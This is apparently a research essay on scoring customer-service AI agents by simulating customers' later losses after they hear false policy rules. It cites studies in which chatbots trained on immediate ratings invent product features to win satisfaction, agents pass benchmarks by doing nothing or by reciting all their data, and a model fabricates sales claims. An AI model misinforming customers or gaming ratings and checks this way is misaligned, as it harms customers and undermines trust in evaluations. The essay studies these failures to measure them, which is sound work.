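In one example, television A ($1,860) and television C ($1,438) both have 8K resolution. A customer who buys C scores 1, and one who buys A scores 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that television B ($1,010) also had 8K resolution, although the shop's data didn't give its resolution. She bought B, and she scores −1 if its resolution turns out to be lower.

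During training on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell. With the model Llama-2-7b and one common training method, average satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and average utility at −0.71. Utility is negative only when a customer buys something that doesn't meet their requirement, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have done so. When customers instead gave their ratings after learning how the purchase had turned out, average satisfaction ended at 0.41 and average utility at 0.18.

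Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of another model, Llama-3-8b.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so a satisfaction survey at that point would not have shown the difference. The researchers assigned the requirements and paid everyone $1.10, so nobody lost money on a bad purchase.

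The simulation can be fairly rough when its purpose is training. The most important requirement is that the chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome by what it says. Liang and colleagues normally used a large model to play the customer and simulate the outcome. When they used the small model they were training instead, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. In a test, however, a wrongly simulated outcome directly affects the agent's score, so a program should work out the outcome from the company's written policy, and the language model should only choose what the customer does.

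The scoring also has to distinguish between customers who buy nothing because the shop has no suitable television and those who buy nothing because the chatbot falsely told them so. Both score 0, but the second group missed a television that would have suited them. The simulated shop also has no calendar, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with several stages would need a more elaborate simulation. A 30-day return period is one such process.

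### Adding a follow-up phase

A *follow-up phase* would begin where a benchmark episode now ends, at the stop marker. It could work like this:

1. Save the transcript and the database, and run the usual end-state check.
2. Give the simulated customer her own instructions and the messages she saw, but not the policy, the agent's tool results or the expected outcome.
3. Show her a list of actions, including checking the rule elsewhere and doing nothing, and let her choose one.
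4. Carry out the choice in a simulated world that includes her money and belongings as well as the company's records.
5. Move the clock to the next date on which she could act, and offer her the list again. Continue until every relevant deadline has passed.
6. Apply the company's true policy to everything she does, including refusing late requests and charging fees.
7. Add up her final position: her money plus the value of what she has, with hours spent recorded separately.
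8. Go back to the saved transcript, replace the false rule with the true one, and run steps 2 to 7 again.
9. Repeat the pair of runs many times and average the difference.

With n pairs of runs, the result is

average loss = (1/n) × Σ (W_true − W_false)

where W_true is the customer's final position after hearing the true rule and W_false is her position after hearing the false one.

Most of these parts already exist in other simulations. The customer-service tasks in *PersonaChatBench* (2026) hide the policy, the tool results and the correct outcome from the customer. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated customers web search and actions such as cancelling an order or rescheduling an exam. Some of these actions run on mock software that returns realistic replies and error messages. The same approach would let the lamp customer look up the return period or try to send the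 lamp back on day 45. But a VISTA run ends with the interaction, and the score depends on the agent's replies.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) comes closer to simulating the whole follow-up phase. In its car-rental market, each renter has a day of errands and chooses one action in each free hour. The rental contract includes an add-on costing up to $12, which the renter pays for unless she cancels it online before a deadline buried in a twenty-clause agreement. She also pays up to $15 if she returns the car without enough fuel. The program charges her according to the contract and totals her spending, including a $120 taxi bill if she never gets a car.

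The renter's instructions don't mention any fee or deadline, so the simulation doesn't prompt her to avoid them. A follow-up phase shouldn't prompt her either. If its list of actions includes "return the lamp before day 30", she can learn the true rule from the list. A neutral action such as "contact the shop and say what you want" would be better, and the list should be the same whether she was told the true rule or a false one. The number of dates on which she is asked to act also matters, because asking her every morning what she wants to do about the lamp would remind her of it daily.

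*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who cook, tidy up or change phone settings with an AI assistant's guidance. The clock keeps running while the assistant prepares its answer, so good advice can arrive too late to stop a mistake. Each simulated person has low, medium or high trust in AI, which affects how much evidence they want before accepting advice. The main score is how often the person finishes the task in time, which was 53.5% of cases with the best assistant tested, Claude Opus 5.5. A customer-service test would have to cover weeks instead of seconds, but it could skip the days when nothing happens.

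Replacing the false rule can mean rerunning part of the conversation. In the lamp conversation, someone can change "90 days" to "30 days" and leave the rest alone. But if the customer had answered "Great, I'll decide after the holidays", that reply would no longer make sense after the edit. The test would then have to restart from the corrected message and save the new ending. This takes longer, and the agent might state a different false rule the second time.

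### A bereavement-fare task

In an example with invented numbers, an airline charges $800 for a return ticket and $400 at its bereavement fare, and customers must apply for the lower fare before they travel. A customer asks how the discount works, and the service agent tells her she can apply up to 90 days after the flight. She thanks it and sends the stop marker. The agent passes because the task's author expected no change to the database.

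The follow-up phase now lets her buy a ticket, contact the airline, read its website, look at other airlines or do nothing. In one run, she buys the full-fare ticket on day 1, flies on day 4 and applies for the discount on day 20. The program checks that date against the true rule and rejects her application, so she has paid $800. When the same customer is told the true rule, she applies first and pays $400.

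Suppose 100 pairs of runs turn out as follows.

| What the customer does | Runs after the false rule | Runs after the true rule | Fare paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at full fare and applies after the flight | 60 | 0 | $800 |
| Reads the true rule online and applies before the flight | 25 | 0 | $400 |
| Applies before the flight without checking | 10 | 95 | $400 |
| Stays at home | 5 | 5 | $0 |

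The reliance rate is 60%, and the average loss is 60 × $400 / 100 = $240. The value of the trip cancels out because the same 95 customers fly in both sets of runs. If the true rule had kept some of them home, the author would also have to decide what the trip was worth to them.

A dispute would add another set of choices after the airline refuses the refund. Each of the 60 customers could give up, complain or go to a small-claims tribunal. Suppose 40 give up and 15 each accept a $100 voucher. The other five each pay $100 to file a claim. Four of them win $400 each and get their fees back, and one loses. If the vouchers are worth their face value, customers recover $3,100 and lose $100 in fees, so the average loss falls from $240 to $210.

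The clock would have to run for more than a year to cover a case like Moffatt's. Any estimate of the chance of winning would also be little better than a guess, because so few tribunals have decided cases like this. The $240 should therefore be the main result, with the $210 reported beside it.

### A missed-claim task

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an airline delivers a passenger's suitcase three days late, after she has spent $150 on clothes. The airline's policy covers these costs if she claims within 21 days. When she writes to confirm that the suitcase has arrived, she asks about the clothes, and the agent tells her that the airline pays only for bags that never turn up. The database correctly shows the suitcase as delivered.

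In most of the follow-up runs, she does nothing. Day 21 passes, and she can no longer make a claim that would have succeeded. A test can detect this loss only by comparing these runs with runs in which she hears the true rule. If 80 out of 100 customers claim after hearing the true rule and 20 out of 100 claim after hearing the false one, the average loss is 60 × $150 / 100 = $90 per customer.

This is the kind of case that complaint records are most likely to miss. A simulation can find it because the author knows the claim was valid. But the simulated time has to run past the deadline, because on day 10 a passenger who will never claim looks the same as one who plans to claim next week.

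### Other simulations that score customers' decisions

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace measures results in dollars. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market in which AI assistants shop on behalf of customers. They search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with AI agents that represent the businesses, and pay. The customer's utility is

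utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 if it misses any. Her value is twice the average price of the items she wants.

One of the customers wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If flautas cost $11 on average, the meal is worth $22 to her. If she pays $10 at a restaurant with both features, her utility is $12. If she pays the same price because the restaurant's agent falsely told her that it has live music, her utility is −$10, which is $22 lower. Bansal and colleagues add up utility across all customers and compare the total with the highest possible total, reached when everyone buys from the cheapest restaurant that meets their needs.

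The marketplace calculates utility from the payment, so nobody discovers a problem later or asks for a refund. Bansal and colleagues designed the software so that others can add actions such as refunds and reviews. In their results, the assistants tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers. Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4, customers' total utility fell by 65% when the number of results rose from three to a hundred. A follow-up phase should therefore keep its list of actions short and shuffle the order.

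A benchmark should score what customers end up with, not just whether they buy. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences and found more misrepresentation in their sales pitches afterward. One model advertised a case as silicone, a detail it had made up. A test that counted only sales would reward that pitch if the customer bought the case.

Choosing an action and going through with it are separate steps, and a simulator can treat them separately. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, did this for chatbots that recommend products. Their simulated shopper, Hesitator, first rules out products that break a firm requirement, such as a budget, and scores the rest. If the best one is good enough, she buys it with probability

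P = sin²(arcsin(√0.5) − d/2)

where d measures how much the choice overloads her. With no overload, d is 0 and she buys half the time. If d is 0.5, the probability falls to 26%. A language model judges how overloading the situation is, but the effect on buying comes from an analysis of 99 experimental results with real people.

Li and colleagues also added this step to three existing simulators. They expected people to buy less often as overload increased, but without the step, simulated customers in one of the simulators, PersonaLens, bought electronics in 60% of sessions under low overload and 70% under severe overload. With the step, the rate fell from 90% under low overload to 35% under severe overload. Each figure comes from only 40 sessions, but the drop is large.

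The same separation would suit the lamp customer. The language model could decide that she wants to return the lamp, and a probability based on human data could determine whether she does. Language models seem to need this because they drop plans less readily than people do. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) found that simulated customers in sales chats went on considering purchases that real customers had dropped. But no analysis like the one behind Hesitator exists for false rules. Until one does, a benchmark could run the follow-up phase with several probabilities and report how much the loss changes.

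### When the simulated customer knows the true rule

The training data of the language model playing the customer may include text about Air Canada's bereavement policy or Moffatt. The simulated customer might then apply for the discount before flying, whatever the service agent said, and the false rule would look harmless.

Telling the model to forget doesn't fully work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, had language models play people who had never heard of certain real products and organisations. When asked, the simulated people always denied knowing them. But they rated the ones with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented ones with similar names. The difference may come partly from the names, but it shows that asking a simulated customer what she knows isn't a sufficient check.

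Limiting the information a model can use works better than only telling it to play a role. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked models to take a reading test as ten-year-olds. The models answered 96–99% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for real pupils, and the more capable models were less realistic. When Balog and Bakken limited how much of the text a model could use for its answers, the results moved closer to the pupils'.

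Withholding the policy document from a simulated customer doesn't remove what the model learned about real airlines in training. So the task's author should invent the airline and draw its deadlines at random, making a deadline of "90 days" correct in some tasks and false in others. A customer who sees the same conversation in both kinds of task should make the same choices. If her choices differ, something in her instructions reveals the rule.

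Inventing details takes work. Lee and colleagues generated 1,158 fake names and had to discard 697 because at least one model's output described them as familiar. Invented companies also have no reputation, so the test can't measure whether people believe a familiar airline more readily than an unknown one. And inventing a company doesn't remove the model's general knowledge, such as the fact that many shops allow about 30 days for returns. Many real customers know this too, so removing that knowledge would make the simulation less realistic.

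### When the same conversation gives different results

A simulated customer may return the lamp in one run and keep it in the next, even if the conversation is the same. This randomness can make a benchmark report harm that the false rule didn't cause. Suppose the true rule and a false rule have exactly the same effect, and the customer returns the $120 lamp half the time after either. If the two runs in each pair are independent, she will return it only after the true rule in 25% of pairs, which looks like an average harm of $30. She will return it only after the false rule in another 25%, which looks like an average benefit of $30. These cancel out in the average loss, but a benchmark that reports harm and benefit separately, as it should, would report $30 of each.

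To fix this, the program can calculate the probability that the customer returns the lamp after each version of the conversation, then use one random number between 0 and 1 to decide the outcome of both runs. If the probabilities are equal, her choices will always match. If they are 50% after the true rule and 20% after the false one, the runs will differ in 30% of pairs, and the harm will be $36. This method assumes that if the false rule makes customers less likely to return the lamp overall, it doesn't make any individual customer more likely to return it.

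Huang and Xiao gave their paired markets the same random draws. They also ran an unchanged market twice to see how much the results varied when nothing was changed. For a single market, the difference was $2.60 per renter per day. The effects on renters without an assistant turned out to be smaller than that, so they needed 30 markets to detect them. A customer-service benchmark could also measure this variation by running the true rule twice and comparing the results.

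The number of runs needed depends on how rarely customers rely on the false statement. If 30% of customers lose $120, 100 pairs of runs give an average loss of $36 with a standard error of about $5.50. If only 3% do, as in the earlier invented example of customers who hear about the return period in passing, the average is $3.60, and it takes about 3,200 pairs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that. With three decision dates, that means more than 19,000 choices for one false statement. Each choice is short, and the program can reuse probabilities it has already calculated, but a whole benchmark would still take a lot of computation, so it would make sense to start with the false rules that could cost customers the most.

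### When a task has several acceptable endings

The end-state check needs one correct database, so task authors heavily restrict the customer's choices. A follow-up phase restores those choices. With six possible actions on each of three dates, a customer could take up to 216 different paths, which is too many for task authors to write out the correct database for each.

The end-state check can run before the follow-up phase begins, so the agent still passes or fails on the saved database, whatever the customer does later. For the follow-up phase, the benchmark's author writes rules for calculating the outcome instead of listing every outcome. Liang and colleagues' utility score already works for all four of the customer's choices. Zheng and colleagues similarly check whether conditions such as "the dishes are in the dishwasher" hold at the end, however the person got there.

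Tasks also become harder to write, because calculating the loss requires prices, deadlines and a value for anything the customer might keep. A mistake in the code that applies the return policy would affect every run, so someone should work through a few cases by hand and compare the answers with the code's. Users of the benchmark would have to read the pass rate and the loss in dollars together, since an agent could do well on one and badly on the other.

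### When agents avoid answering

An agent can avoid stating false rules by never explaining a policy, and existing benchmarks already reward similar inaction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks, because some tasks expect no change to the database and require no particular text. Hindsight simulation has the same weakness, since a chatbot that drives every customer away gives customers an average utility of 0, compared with −0.71 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

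Agents can also leave out part of an answer. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only the $950 one, and she buys it. She learns that it has adjustable racks, but not that she could have saved $180, so she doesn't mark the chatbot down when she rates it later.

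One solution is to measure the customer's result against the best one available to her. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) scores AI buyers this way, so rejecting a good offer and accepting a bad one both count as losses. In a follow-up phase, the program would replace the agent's refusal with the true answer and compare the results, as it does for a false rule.

Suppose the agent in the suitcase task had said that it couldn't advise on claims, and 50 out of 100 passengers then claimed anyway. That is 30 fewer than the 80 who claim after hearing the true rule, so the average loss is 30 × $150 / 100 = $45. This is between the $0 loss from the true answer and the $90 loss from the false one. The benchmark should report the $45 separately, because the agent was unhelpful but didn't misinform anyone.

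The author then has to decide which questions the agent was supposed to answer. This is easy when the customer asked about the clothes, but harder when she never mentioned them and the agent could have told her about the claim anyway. If every omission counts against the agent, its safest strategy is to recite the whole policy to everyone. On τ-bench, an agent that outputs all the data it has does even better than the one that does nothing, passing 40% of airline tasks and 9.6% of shop tasks. A follow-up phase could discourage this by charging for the customer's reading time or by letting her remember only part of a long message, but someone would have to choose the hourly rate or how much she remembers.

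## Would simulated customers rely on false rules as people do?

A follow-up phase converts the simulated customer's actions into a dollar figure, so the figure is only as realistic as those actions. No published study seems to have given people and simulated customers the same false rule and compared what they did next. The closest studies compare how the two groups talk, or what they decide about other matters after reading a chatbot's answer. Simulated customers differ from people in both respects, but some of the differences would make them rely on false rules more often than people do, and others less often.

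### Simulated customers are more cooperative

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, then gave the same role to 31 language models. The service agent, GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of the episodes with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

Simulated customers make the agent's job easier. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people. It also changed its approach more than twice as often, with messages such as "On second thought, let me try giving you my email instead". Real customers were more likely to complain. A customer who works around an agent's mistakes would probably also accept a false rule, so simulated customers would believe false rules more readily than people do. This evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from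 counts of words and phrases, and a polite customer can still look up the policy.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar test on 18 of the shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers were again about twice as polite as people, and they asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people. Asking more questions gives customers more chances to discover that a rule is false, so simulated customers would believe false rules less often than people do.

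Real customers also made more mistakes than simulated ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed episodes from each group and blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of those with real customers and 40.0% of those with simulated ones. Someone who skims a message may never notice that it says "90 days" and so can't rely on it, whereas a language model processes every word.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven user simulators with 1,000 real conversations with general chatbots on 16 subjects. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback and revealed more about themselves than the real users did, which again suggests that they would believe too readily.

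*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations about coding and another 5,000 about writing. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, two groups of real users differed by 0.028 on coding, while the closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246. Combining simulators that behave differently narrowed the gap. This suggests that a benchmark with one simulator may lack some kinds of customer, perhaps including the very suspicious and the very careless, but it does not clearly show whether simulators believe false information more or less readily than people do.

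All four studies tested what was said in conversation, and the two on τ-bench also measured whether the agent completed the task. None tracked what the customer did afterward.

### Simulated customers may know too much

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares how often real and simulated users object after a chatbot challenges or endorses something they said. For each of 1,777 real conversations, a simulator, GPT-6 Luna, read the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A second model judged whether the chatbot had been right.

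| What the assistant did | Who replied | Objected when the assistant was right | Objected when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | Real users | 19% | 24% |
| Challenged the user | GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 49% |
| Endorsed the user's view | Real users | 7% | 12% |
| Endorsed the user's view | GPT-6 Luna | 16% | 58% |

A false rule that favors the customer is most like a wrong endorsement, where the agent agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. For example, a customer hopes she can still return a lamp, and the agent wrongly agrees. Luna objected to wrong endorsements almost five times as often as real users did, even though objecting meant correcting the opinion it was supposed to hold. A simulated customer like this would believe false rules less often than real customers do.

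But Luna can only correct errors it recognises, so using invented companies and deadlines in the benchmark should reduce this bias. Instructions are less effective. When Huang told Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew, its objections to wrong endorsements fell from 56.6% to 41.3%, but its objections to wrong challenges barely changed.

The bias also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 objected much more often than people did, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 objected slightly less often than people did. Huang tested only what customers said, and a customer can object to a rule and still follow it, as some of the laptop participants followed advice they doubted.

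### From believing to deciding

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave seven language models the questions from an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., and compared the models' choices with people's. In that experiment, 50 people saw a question and the first few words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to use the answer or look it up. The ranges below cover five subjects, from college mathematics to law.

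| Who decided | Confident wording ("I'm certain it's") | Moderate ("I think it's") | Doubtful ("I'm not sure it's") |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83–90% used the answer | 50–60% | 6–15% |
| Mistral Small | 33–53% | 24–45% | 7–15% |
| Qwen 72B | 2–63% | 0–51% | 0–1% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 86–100% | 86–99% | 66–93% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that tells a customer "you have 90 days" sounds confident, so the first column is the most relevant. Most of the models would have relied on the answer less often than people did, and Phi slightly more often. In the more controlled of Wang and Hu's two tests, the best model, Mistral Small, differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 27.2 for guessing the overall human average every time.

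Small changes to the test also affected the results. Swapping which of two letters meant "use the answer" changed one model's rate by up to 24.8 points in one category. All seven models had openly available weights, and leading commercial models may do better. Nobody saw the full answers, so the experiment measured willingness to trust an AI without a chance to notice that it was wrong.

Simulated people may also act on their beliefs too consistently. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, took surveys in which 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea had rated false claims about health, climate and politics, and had language models answer as the same people. Belief in a claim was more strongly associated with willingness to share it among the simulated people than among the real ones.

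If the same is true of customers, a simulated customer who believes she has 90 days to return a lamp will plan around that deadline too reliably, while a real customer with the same belief may still return it in the first week. A simulated customer who doubts the rule may be too quick to ignore it. However, the surveys asked only about willingness to share a claim, which is different from spending money because of it.

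Chen compared simulators with customers who had real decisions to make, using 2,790 sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service where parents look for partners for their adult children. Payment records showed that 793 ended in a purchase. At several points in a conversation, a simulator read the conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message.

For parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The simulated messages were also nearly twice as likely to show the parent considering a purchase. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest mostly fixed this, but made it too resistant when playing parents who later paid.

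This bias could raise or lower the reliance rate, depending on the false rule. A simulated traveller who hears that she can claim a discount after her flight may buy the ticket too readily. A simulated passenger who hears that the airline won't pay for her clothes may keep pressing a claim that a real passenger would drop. The benchmark would then overstate the harm from false promises and understate the harm from false refusals, which complaint records already tend to miss. Chen measured real action only for people, because the simulated parents wrote one message at a time and never paid or walked away.

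### People and simulated patients after the same kind of conversation

The closest test of a follow-up phase is a medical trial. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten written scenarios. Each person then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

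The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Most people could complete two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers. The researchers later repeated the three chatbot conditions with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told the simulated patient that it had no medical knowledge and ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, producing 300 conversations in total.

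| Who answered | Chose the right course of action | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 44.2% | Under 34.5% |
| Simulated patients using a chatbot | 57.3% | 60.7% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people using their own sources, but were worse at naming a relevant condition. Part of the problem was that people left important information out of their first message, as happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People also failed to use good answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, about twice as often as people named one afterwards.

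The simulated patients' average was too high, but their lack of variety is a bigger problem for measuring reliance. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course or none did. If half of all real customers would act on a particular false rule, a simulator like this might produce a rate of 0% or 100%, and more runs wouldn't help because each would simulate nearly the same customer. The standard errors for a follow-up phase would be small even though the result was badly wrong.

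Simulated patients' scores also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about three points higher. The relationship was similar or weaker for the other two chatbots. Simulated patients' and people's scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

The trial doesn't show whether simulated customers would believe false rules more or less often than people do. If the simulated patients did better because they followed the chatbot more closely, they would probably follow bad advice more closely too. If they did better because GPT-4o was drawing on its own medical knowledge, they would reject bad advice more often than people do. Accuracy scores can't separate these explanations, but researchers could test them by looking only at conversations in which the chatbot recommended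 the wrong course and counting how many people and simulated patients chose it.

Even this trial measured decisions rather than actions. The participants weren't ill and nobody called an ambulance. They also answered straight after the conversation, whereas a lamp customer has weeks in which to forget the rule, check it or change her mind. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones might communicate better with patients.

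### Setting the reliance rate from human data

One remedy is to have the simulated customer act on the false rule with a probability taken from human data, instead of letting the language model decide. The simulated shopper Hesitator also takes purchase decisions away from the language model. In Wang and Hu's experiment, using the average human rate for each kind of wording would have cut the error from 22.5 points to 3.2. That figure is too optimistic, because the averages come from the same results they are meant to predict.

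The human rate also has to fit the situation. Rates from experiments would be far too high for a customer who hears about the return period in passing. A benchmark needs separate rates for customers who asked about the rule and those who didn't, for generous and strict rules, and for actions that cost money and those that only require waiting.

To measure these rates, researchers could have people play the customer in part of the follow-up phase and reduce their cash bonus if they miss a deadline or buy the wrong ticket. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend testing agents broadly with simulated customers, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain.

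Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a method called statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to estimate the simulator's error and correct for it. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = simulated rate in all conversations + (human rate − simulated rate in the shared sample)

For example, simulated customers might rely on the false rule in 70% of 10,000 conversations. People also play the customer in 200 of those conversations. In those 200, people rely on the rule 45% of the time and simulated customers 75% of the time. The corrected rate is 70% + (45% − 75%) = 40%.

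This correction helps only if the simulator can predict which customers will rely on the rule. If its choices are unrelated to people's, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 4.7 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 human answers alone. In that case, the researchers would do better to ignore the simulator and use the human rate of 45%.

A correction based on the reliance rate of one shop's customers may also fail to carry over to other customers. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) trained simulated people on pilot data from vaccination trials in Sweden and Ghana. The simulated people came to resemble those in the pilots, but they also reproduced the pilots' sampling errors. In Ghana, they showed a weakened version of the treatment's effect in the pilot villages and almost none of it elsewhere.

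Agreement between several simulators is no substitute for human data. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, distinguishes agreement from validity and argues that any correction must be checked against human evidence. Mehri and colleagues found that most of their simulators behaved alike, so agreement among five of them may be little better evidence than a result from one.

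When there is no good estimate of how often people rely on a false rule, a benchmark can report the average loss across a range of rates. In the bereavement-fare example, each customer who relied on the false rule lost $400, so the average loss is $40 if 10% of customers rely on it, $200 if half do, and $360 if 90% do.

The range should cover each false rule separately, because the ranking of agents can depend on it. Suppose one agent misstates the bereavement rule in 5% of its conversations, and another falsely denies the $150 suitcase claim in 12%. If customers are equally likely to act on both rules, the first agent always does more harm. But if 50% act on the bereavement rule and 80% on the suitcase rule, the average harm per conversation is $10 for the first agent and $14.40 for the second. The benchmark should report whether its ranking holds across all plausible combinations of these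 rates.

### Calibrating the rate from company records

A company could measure how its own customers rely on false rules. It would search its logged conversations for statements that contradicted the policy in force that day, have staff confirm the errors, and link each conversation to the customer's later records. It would then compare those customers with similar ones who had asked the same question and been told the true rule.

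In an invented example, 1,000 customers heard that they had 90 days to return a lamp, and 1,000 similar customers heard the correct 30.

| | Told 90 days | Told 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the lamp by day 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Tried to return it between day 31 and day 90 | 30 | 5 |

If the groups are otherwise alike, the false rule stopped about 30 customers in every 1,000 from returning their lamps on time, a reliance rate of 3%. Only 25 extra customers tried to return a lamp late. The other five may have discovered the true rule after the deadline and given up. No individual record would show this, so they can be detected only by comparing the groups.

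Each kind of record has its own weaknesses:

| Record | Possible sign of reliance | Other explanations or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Later bookings | A customer buys a full-price ticket after hearing that she can claim a discount later | She might have bought it anyway, and purchases from other companies don't appear |
| Repeat contacts | She asks for the refund the agent promised | She may be checking a rule she doubts, or have a different problem |
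| Refund claims | She applies after the true deadline | Some people apply late without being misinformed, and those who wrongly believe they have no claim never apply |
| Complaints | She reports a loss | Most people don't complain, and some don't know that anything went wrong |

The last gap may be large. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered 70.6% of the episodes that failed τ-bench's check successful, though some of those failures probably came from faults in the check.

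The hardest problem is that agents don't misinform customers at random, so customers who hear false rules could differ from the rest in ways that also affect what they do next. Agents may make more mistakes in long or unusual conversations. They may also give in to customers who push for a longer deadline, and who may already be planning a late return. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

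Other problems would hide reliance. If the search misses some false statements, misinformed customers end up in the comparison group and the difference shrinks. If staff honour the 90-day promise out of goodwill, the customer has relied on the rule but lost nothing. A customer may return to the shop in person or use a different email address, so her conversation can't be matched to her purchase.

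An accidental error with a clear start and end would give better evidence. If a faulty document made the agent say "90 days" for two weeks in March, the company could compare customers who asked about returns in those weeks with those who asked just before or after. Which rule a customer heard would then depend mostly on when she asked rather than on who she was. A sale or holiday during those two weeks could still distort the result.

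The company shouldn't misinform customers deliberately, and once it finds an error it should correct everyone who can still act. But it could randomly choose half of all conversations and automatically email the customer the written policy at the end. If it later found that some customers had heard a false rule, it could compare those who got the email with those who didn't. The difference would show how much harm the email prevented, but it would understate how much customers relied on the false rule, because some wouldn't read the email.

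Chen's study is the closest published example of linking conversations to later action, though it was about sales rather than false rules. It matched each conversation to a verified payment and cut everything after the first payment, so that later messages couldn't reveal the outcome. Chen reports that earlier attempts to draw causal conclusions from such records had failed, and so asked only whether real and simulated customers behaved alike. Estimating a reliance rate requires answering the harder causal question.

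### When the customer is an AI agent

Some customers will send their own AI agent to deal with the company. A benchmark can test this case without simulating a person, by running the agent those customers use, with the same tools, memory and spending limit, and observing whether it acts on a false rule.

Several behaviors that would be faults in a simulated person are accurate in this test, because the agent may behave the same way in real use. If it knows an airline's real bereavement policy from its training data, it may also use that knowledge when it books a real trip. If it makes the same choice in all ten runs, it may do the same for thousands of customers. One false rule could then cause all of them a loss at once, whereas a group of people would include some who checked the rule. The result would apply only to the agent tested, and an update to that agent could change it.

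An agent can also carry out a bad plan more reliably than a person. After hearing "90 days", it might set a reminder to return the lamp on day 85 and miss the real deadline every time. Or it might first spend a few seconds reading the shop's policy page. Its instructions and tools could affect this choice as much as the model does. The assistants in Bansal and colleagues' simulated marketplace tended to accept the first offer they received, which suggests that some would not check.

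If the agent reports back before acting, the person still decides whether to wait. The agent may tell her that she has 90 days without mentioning that this came from the shop's chatbot. The benchmark would need human data on how people decide in this case. They might rely on the false rule at a different rate than customers who speak to the shop themselves, because they are trusting their own assistant. If the agent acts without asking, the person can lose money because of a statement she never saw. Her loss should still count, since the agent relied on the false rule on her behalf.

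## Could the harm be scored from the transcript alone?

The false rule is already in the transcript, so a judge that compares everything the service agent says with the written policy will find "90 days" and fail the agent. Simulating a customer who then keeps a lamp too long may therefore look unnecessary, especially since this follow-up phase needs a simulated world, thousands of extra model calls and a reliance rate that nobody has measured.

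Much of this objection is right. Cao and colleagues ran a policy-faithfulness check on τ-bench and found false rules in passing runs. The judge in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) lists every factual claim the agent makes and checks each against the policy. An invented fee, deadline or required step counts as false even if the agent also states the real charge correctly, so an agent couldn't pass by giving the 30-day rule and then making up an exception.

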